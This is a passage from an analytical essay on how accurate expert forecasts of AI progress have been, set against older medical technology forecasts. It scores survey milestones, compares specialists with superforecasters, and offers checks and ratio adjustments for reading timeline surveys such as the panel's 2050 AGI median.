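| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Disputed | Perhaps 0.1 |
| Drive a truck | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet due | – |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due | – |
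| Work as a surgeon | 2016 | 2053 | Not yet due | – |

The late milestones are mostly physical tasks. Robots can fold clothes, but the survey's milestone required the quality and speed of a median shop employee. In 2023, after the original date had passed, researchers still expected this to take up to ten more years. The forecast for Angry Birds, a puzzle game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, is an odder failure. In 2016, researchers expected AI to reach this milestone sooner than any other that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared. That paper reports a 2019 survey in which the date for Angry Birds had moved about two years later, while the dates for 13 of the 18 milestones had moved earlier.

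The accuracy of the forecast for StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, depends on how strictly the milestone is read. The milestone required a program that worked from video of the screen and beat the very best players at least half the time. In 2019 AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it received its information through a special interface. The ratio is 0.6 if AlphaStar counts, but otherwise the milestone was not met by the forecast date.

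The two research milestones are disputed because their wording requires the system to work independently. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, as Williams describes. This surely counts as proving many theorems, but the survey also required the system to come up with the theorems, and many of these results answered questions people had already posed. For the milestone on machine learning papers, a start-up announced in 2025 that a paper its system had produced had passed review at a leading language processing conference, with people checking the manuscript. Whether that counts depends on how much checking "without more input from humans" allows.

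Judged against the milestones reached so far, the 2016 survey looks like a fair forecast with a consistent slant. Its dates were a little late for language and too early for robots. Its average would have been a roughly accurate guide to AI in general in 2022, but would have given no warning about mathematics. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers moved their dates earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, while the date for publishable theorems hardly changed.

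### Specialists and superforecasters

The 2022 tournament allows a more exact comparison, because participants gave probabilities and the institute scored them. From June to October that year, 169 people forecast dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, answered shorter-term questions about technology, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

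Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The figures are the probabilities each group had given to the actual result.

| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
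| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the benchmarks, a low probability isn't necessarily a bad forecast, since someone who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges will give 10% to whichever one comes up. Comparing the groups is more informative, and the specialists did better on all four questions. The Olympiad result is the simplest to score because it is a yes-or-no question. The specialists had a squared error of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, while an answer of 50% would have had an error of 0.25.

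Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, much as vaccine experts and trained forecasters had been in 2020. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

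Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Specialists in the field expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the actual 0.01 million. Building and financing equipment took longer than expected, as it did for many medical devices, while software test scores rose faster than expected.

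The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found no link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of disaster by 2100, so accuracy in forecasting benchmarks doesn't show whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. Few questions had resolved, so the study could have missed a modest link.

### Forecasts one to three years ahead

Forecasters underestimated AI in the tournament, but they may not always do so. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of a forecasting tournament on AI in which 69 of 111 questions had been resolved. The analysis cites a 2021 study of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon.

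Forecasts for 2025 were also slightly too high. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that forecasters overestimated benchmark scores, though not by enough to justify a large change of view. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had given higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. This suggests that near-term results can test some long-range views. Such tests work only where people disagree about the speed of progress, since two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about how well those scores reflect the ability to do real work.

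ForecastBench scores AI models on predictions of real events and compares them with superforecasters. In a February 2026 report, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, earlier than the other groups expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of this forecast, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the question. AI may already have beaten the superforecasters' score, or may still be a few points short.

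*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the institute had concluded that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters. In Metaculus's own contest over the summer, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In spring 2025 the professionals had led by about 20 points. Parity looks well supported, but the forecast was about AI beating the superforecasters, and these results don't show whether it has.

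### The panel's dates of 2050 and 2047

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is a panel that has answered new questions every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with the 16 minutes AI Impacts estimated for its own. The panel also includes a broader range of people. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts in one early round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy institutes. A separate group of 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public answered the same questions.

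The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers collected that April and May. The panel forecast whether and when a commercial AI system would be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Such a system would count as existing once more than half of the panel agreed that it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it did happen, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and a median date of 2047.

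The panel's median answers imply even odds by about 2057, not 2050, because the 2050 date assumes the event happens this century. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%. The panel's conditional chance reaches 75% in 2065, which makes the overall chance 60%, and a rough interpolation between the two dates gives 2057. The estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate questions.

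The panel's date is also surprisingly late compared with the one from AI Impacts. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The panel's forecast should have been earlier, because its standard leaves out physical work and allows higher costs, and because the panel had seen more than two further years of rapid progress. The panel's economists and policy staff may expect slower progress than machine learning researchers do, and its criterion requires a product on sale and a majority vote, which could both come later than the capability. A footnote in the same report describes a different test, in which AI must surpass the top human performance, so the panel's wording isn't entirely settled.

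Panellists also forecast results on a benchmark from METR, a group that tests AI models. It measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, where a task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. The top result was about 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a model from Anthropic. In less than three weeks, the top result had made 84% of the rise that the median expert expected over eight months.

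Respondents who answered before 8 May didn't know this, but later ones may have, so the forecast can't be scored cleanly. The new information suggests that the experts' date for eight-hour tasks, 2030, is too late. The superforecasters said 2028. In an earlier round on AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts usually expected more progress where the two groups differed, so neither group consistently expects faster progress.

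The panel has raised its ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale on which credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8, the average among those who answered both times rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Individual forecasters' dates have been less steady. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes two well-known forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

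### AI at work

Forecasts of how much people will use AI are fewer, and most are not yet due. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected this to reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The 40% forecast was due in 2023, but nobody can score it because there is no agreed count of paid tasks and no test for whether a task can be automated. People at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than the rest, as the AGI delegates had in 2012 and 2013.

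The panel's median expert expected workers to use generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in 18% of American work hours in 2030. The starting point was an estimate of 4.1% for November 2024, from a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They estimated 5.7% for August 2025, a rise of about two percentage points a year. Reaching 18% by the end of 2030 would require about 2.3 points a year. On this evidence the forecast is close to the current pace, although nine months is a short period and the measure depends on workers' own estimates of their time.

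The share of hours is a poor measure of how much work AI does in them. A person who asks a chatbot one question and a person who gives it a day's programming may both report an hour of use. Income is an alternative measure. In Epoch AI's exercise, the leading AI companies earned more in 2025 than forecasters had expected, the opposite of the result for benchmarks.

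## How to use the medical record when reading an AI timeline survey

Medical experts' long-range dates were mostly too early, while AI researchers have been too early about robots and too late about mathematics. Someone who reads that experts expect human-level AI by 2050 might still want to correct the date with the longer medical record, usually by moving it later. That correction needs three premises:

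1. AI surveys question the same kind of people as the medical surveys did, specialists who work on the technology.
2. They ask the same kind of question, about when something difficult that doesn't exist yet will exist.
3. Such people give dates that are too early when they answer such questions.

Each premise is partly true. Together they give some reason to move forecasts of how widely people will use AI to later dates, but little reason to do the same for forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

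### Are the people alike?

In both fields, the people who know a technology best usually have a stake in it. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, found that self-rated top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributes top experts' over-optimism to their involvement in the work and their tendency to underestimate the problems of developing an innovation and getting others to use it. The bias was strongest for organisational changes and for the least pioneering innovations, so insiders may be worse at judging how fast others will change than at judging what is possible.

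AI surveys differ in how closely their respondents resemble these insiders. AI Impacts sent its 2023 survey to about 20,000 researchers, and only 7.6% of those who replied had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter, for a survey on progress in 2025. According to Epoch AI, half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for nearly the same milestone. AI progressed between the two surveys, but most of the 17-year gap probably comes from who answered.

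Optimistic forecasts are wrong only if events turn out worse than forecast, and in AI they often haven't. The AI specialists in the 2022 tournament were more optimistic than the superforecasters and more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at about 30% or less. After the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026, a forecast of 81% has a squared error of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% has one of 0.49. Software engineers with more relevant experience have also tended to give slightly more accurate and less optimistic estimates of how long a project will take.

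### Are the questions alike?

Many of the delays in medicine came after a technology was first shown to be feasible, and AI capability questions cover only the time up to that point. The catheter aortic valve took nine years to get from its first patient to American approval and eight more to overtake surgery. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the comparable event for the valve is the first implant in a patient, or even in a pig. An AI company can test a model on thousands of problems in a few days and release it to millions of people soon afterwards, whereas a gene therapy company has to follow patients for ten years to learn whether the effect lasts that long.

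Medicine also faces biological limits. Artificial surfaces make blood clot, human antibodies attack pig organs, and nobody has found a vaccine that reliably protects against HIV. Software doesn't have to survive inside a body, but it depends on chips, electricity and, for physical work, robots. The 2022 forecasters were far too hopeful about other technologies that needed new equipment, such as carbon capture.

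These differences matter less when a survey question covers use as well as capability. Radiologists had accurate software for years before most of them used it, and hospitals, insurers and regulators had as much influence over its adoption as they would have had over that of a new device. Forecasts of AI use in hospitals, courts or schools therefore have much in common with the old forecasts of medical adoption.

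In both medicine and AI, forecasts can go wrong when a question is vague or treats a long chain of steps as one event. Suppose a forecast depends on four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%, but an expert who thinks about only one step will say 80%. The question about automating every occupation also combines many steps, and its answer depends on the slowest occupation. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, with 91 replies, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. AI has since made some of its fastest progress in programming and mathematics, so many respondents probably chose the wrong occupation.

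Competition, by contrast, leads to earlier dates. Several AI companies are pursuing the same goal, and the first to succeed will do so sooner than a typical one would, as happened with the first COVID-19 vaccines.

### Why experts misjudge dates

Doctors who forecast technologies twenty years ahead rarely found out how accurate they had been. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, summarise research showing that experts judge best on repetitive problems that they can break into parts and measure objectively, and above all when they soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every week, and *Overconfident Pessimism* gives that as the reason they are much more accurate than most other experts. The only feedback anyone has had on a forecast of human-level AI is seeing the predicted date pass.

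AI researchers do get quick feedback on narrower tasks, which is a reason to expect smaller errors from them than from doctors. The evidence is mixed:

- Forecasters expected the best score on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, to rise from 44% to 57.1% by 2022, and it reached 67.5%. Experts had underestimated progress even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).
- The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, a model from OpenAI scored 33% on one set of its problems, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports.
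- AI Digest's respondents were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks for 2025. They were 7 percentage points too high on one and 13 and 20 points too low on the others.

The AI Digest forecasts were for only a year ahead, which may explain why they were better. Feedback also takes time to work, since practising on five completed trials made no clear difference to the cancer specialists' forecasts.

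People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Benjamin and colleagues use it to explain why the doctors running clinical trials were so wrong about their own schedules. A third of those doctors put the chance of finishing on time at 90% or higher. Armstrong and Sotala note that managers often estimate a project's length well if they are not directly involved in it. By this reasoning, an AI company's dates for its own next system deserve less trust than researchers' dates for the whole field. There are exceptions, such as the chief executive of Pfizer, whose forecast for his company's vaccine trial was off by only about ten days.

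A stake in the answer can bias a forecast even when the forecaster knows better. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes how Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested technical, psychological and political explanations for bad forecasts in transport projects. Poor data should make forecasts too high about as often as too low. If nearly all the errors favour the project, the likelier cause is optimism or a forecaster who gains from a good figure. One remedy is reference-class forecasting, which starts from how similar projects turned out. Railway planners can use it because many railways have already been built, but there is no earlier case of human-level AI.

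How well experts can date an advance also depends on the kind of obstacle in the way. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress through "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress through new insights, which they consider much harder to date. Paget could give a reasonable minimum for a new drug because companies knew how long the stages of development took, while experts on an HIV vaccine were waiting for an idea. Armstrong and Sotala gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution is very hard to date. Levent Alpöge's proof, which he found with Anthropic's Claude, came 14 years later, in November 2026. Whether human-level AI mostly needs more computing power or new ideas is still in dispute, and an expert's date depends heavily on their answer.

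Armstrong and Sotala also examined AI forecasts, taking the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI from a database of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of the 62 they counted as expert, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

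The comparison between experts and others was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that it probably rested on a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

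| Forecasters | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people working directly on AGI gave the earliest dates, as Tichy's results would suggest. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away remains, but it is much weaker among other AI researchers. Even a strong preference wouldn't prove an error. Japan's forecast date for preventing metastasis kept moving later, and that didn't prove an error either.

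Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that AI has a history of hype and that today's forecasts should be corrected for it. Surveys support that view less well than famous quotations do. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* mentions a survey that the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, in which most of the computer scientists he asked correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. In 2006, about 40% of those who voted at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. The boldest early dates came from individuals who chose to publish them, much as Anderson did for gene therapy.

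### Six checks for a new survey

The checks below are in order because later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, looking for a base rate is useful only once it is clear what event the survey question describes.

1. **Is the question about capability or adoption?** The catheter valve reached its first patient 17 years before it became the usual replacement, so a date for one event is a poor guide to the other. A report's headline may say "AI will do" something when the question asked only whether a laboratory could build it.

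2. **What observable fact would settle the forecast?** Japan's 1992 forecast for gene therapy was early, roughly on time or late, depending on how many diseases count as "many". For Kane, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Patient and Expert Perceptions of the Attainment of Research Milestones*, specialists in Parkinson's disease wrote 11 milestones that anyone could check. One was American approval of a brain stimulator that adjusts itself to the patient's symptoms. In early 2019 the experts gave this a 51% chance within six years, and the FDA approved such a device in February 2025, so even a clear event can fall right at the deadline. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel settles its AGI question by a vote of its own members. Respondents therefore have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

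3. **Who answered, and who didn't?** If European radiologists who used AI were twice as likely to reply in 2024, the true share of users was 31% instead of the reported 48%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets a good standard here. Besides paying respondents and studying the people who hadn't replied, the organisers kept the invitation vague. Women were about two-thirds as likely to answer as the average person invited. The 15% response rate compares with 4% for another large survey of AI researchers. A low rate with such checks is better evidence than a higher one without them.

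4. **What form did the answers take?** Some of RAND's heart specialists in 2001 seem to have given the chance that a treatment would ever reach a patient, and others the share of patients who would get it. In the 2023 AI survey, a change of format doubled the expected wait from 17 years to 34, so a survey that used only one format may have got a very different date with the other. The date may also be conditional, as the panel's 2050 is.

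5. **What did earlier rounds find?** The date for preventing metastasis moved from 1993 to 2023 over five Japanese surveys. Some AI dates have also receded. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with their 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. In 2022 researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs around 2027, although it had reached that milestone in 2021. Their answers may therefore reflect out-of-date knowledge, or a stricter reading of the task, as much as a view of the future. Only rounds with the same wording and a similar group of people are comparable. The 2047 of the 2023 survey and the 2050 of the 2026 panel were both 24 years away when respondents gave them, but that doesn't make them a receding date, because the questions and the people were different.

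6. **How does the forecast compare with a base rate or a simple rule?** Doctors forecasting whether their own trials would finish on time did far worse than the base rate. For AI, a trend is often the only rule available. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance while they had worked in it. If each area kept its average pace, half of the respondents would see theirs reach that level within 19 years, against the 24 years from asking directly about every task. Most said progress had sped up, which would make the trend date earlier still. In the 2022 tournament individual forecasters didn't beat a trend rule, though the Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions concerned rare events or figures that change slowly.

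A survey that fails the first two checks doesn't give a usable date. One that fails a later check may still be useful if you put a wider range around its answer.

### One median, adjusted two ways

The panel's median of 2050 is a convenient example because it has a written definition and a published range. In spring 2026 that date was 24 years away. Multiplying 24 by a waiting-time ratio gives the wait in years if this forecast is wrong by the same proportion as an older one. The medical ratios in the table come from five of the cases scored in earlier sections, and the AI ratios come from milestones AI has already reached.

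| Source of the ratio | Ratio | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| *Medical forecasts* | | |
| COVID-19 vaccine for people at highest risk | 0.6 | 2040 |
| Gene therapy for five diseases | 1.1 | 2052 |
| Implants, median wait for a first patient | 1.3 | 2057 |
| British forecasts of 1969, median | 2.7 | 2091 |
| HIV vaccine | At least 3.1 | 2100 or later |
| *AI milestones already reached* | | |
| Poker | 0.9 | 2048 |
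| Translation | 0.8 | 2045 |
| High-school essay | 0.7 | 2043 |
| Simple Python programs | 0.6 | 2040 |
| Mathematical Olympiad, AI specialists | 0.4 | 2036 |
| Putnam contest | 0.3 | 2033 |
| Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters | 0.2 | 2031 |
| Long-standing mathematics problem | 0.1 | 2028 |

The medical ratios give a wider range of dates (2040 to 2100 or later) than the AI ratios (2028 to 2048). The middle medical case gives 2057 and the middle of the AI cases gives 2038, 19 years earlier, so the panel looks too hopeful when judged by the medical list and too cautious when judged by the AI list.

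According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the panel's median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it arrives this century. Those dates correspond to ratios of about 0.5 and 1.6. A well-calibrated range of this kind should contain about half the cases, and this one contains three of the five medical cases and four of the eight AI cases. The other two medical cases are later than the range, while the other four AI cases are earlier.

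The average of the ratios would be a biased correction factor, because too little time has passed for the longer AI forecasts to have high ratios. In 2023 researchers expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematics problem in 27 years. Only three years have passed, so the ratio can only be about 0.1 or still pending. A 34-year forecast from 2016 can't yet have a ratio above 0.3. Folding laundry, which AI had not mastered by the end of 2025, has a ratio of at least 1.7, and including it would extend the AI range to 2067 or later.

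The medical list has the opposite problem, because many of its forecasts looked only five or ten years ahead and are now half a century old, which leaves time for very large ratios to build up. Ratios from short forecasts are also unreliable when applied to long ones. The Institute of Medicine expected a fully implanted heart pump in one year, and it took eight. Applying that ratio to the panel's forecast gives 2218, but a seven-year delay to a pump is not a good reason to think AGI is two centuries away.

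The estimates also depend on other choices. Counting the first approval as the gene therapy milestone gives a ratio of 0.8 and moves the panel's date to 2045, while requiring twenty diseases gives a ratio of at least 1.4 and a date of 2060 or later. The cases also overlap, since three of the AI entries concern mathematics contests and two of those are the same event. Most of the milestones are single tasks, whereas the panel's question covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The starting date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the date of even odds is about 2057, which makes the AI range 2029 to 2054 and the medical range 2045 to 2122 or later.

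A defensible correction factor would require every question from a defined group of surveys, including unresolved ones, and enough time to check the long-range forecasts. The 39 tasks in the 2023 AI survey could eventually provide some of this evidence. Even then, the factor would apply to new forecasts only if forecasters hadn't already adjusted for their past mistakes.

The ranges can still inform some decisions. The medical range is a reason to avoid irreversible choices that make sense only if AGI arrives by 2050. A university that closed its law school because of the panel's median would be taking the same kind of risk as a hospital that stopped training radiologists in 2016. The AI range is a reason to start early on cheap preparations that take a long time. If a government needs five years to set up a body that can test advanced systems, waiting until the 2040s would be a mistake,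 because under three of the eight AI ratios, AGI arrives no later than 2033.

Someone with a fixed deadline needs a probability, which neither range gives but the panel's answers do. The panel gave an 80% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Together these give roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A pension fund deciding whether to insure against mass job losses in the 2030s could compare that figure with the price of the insurance, then check whether its decision would change at 10% or 40%.
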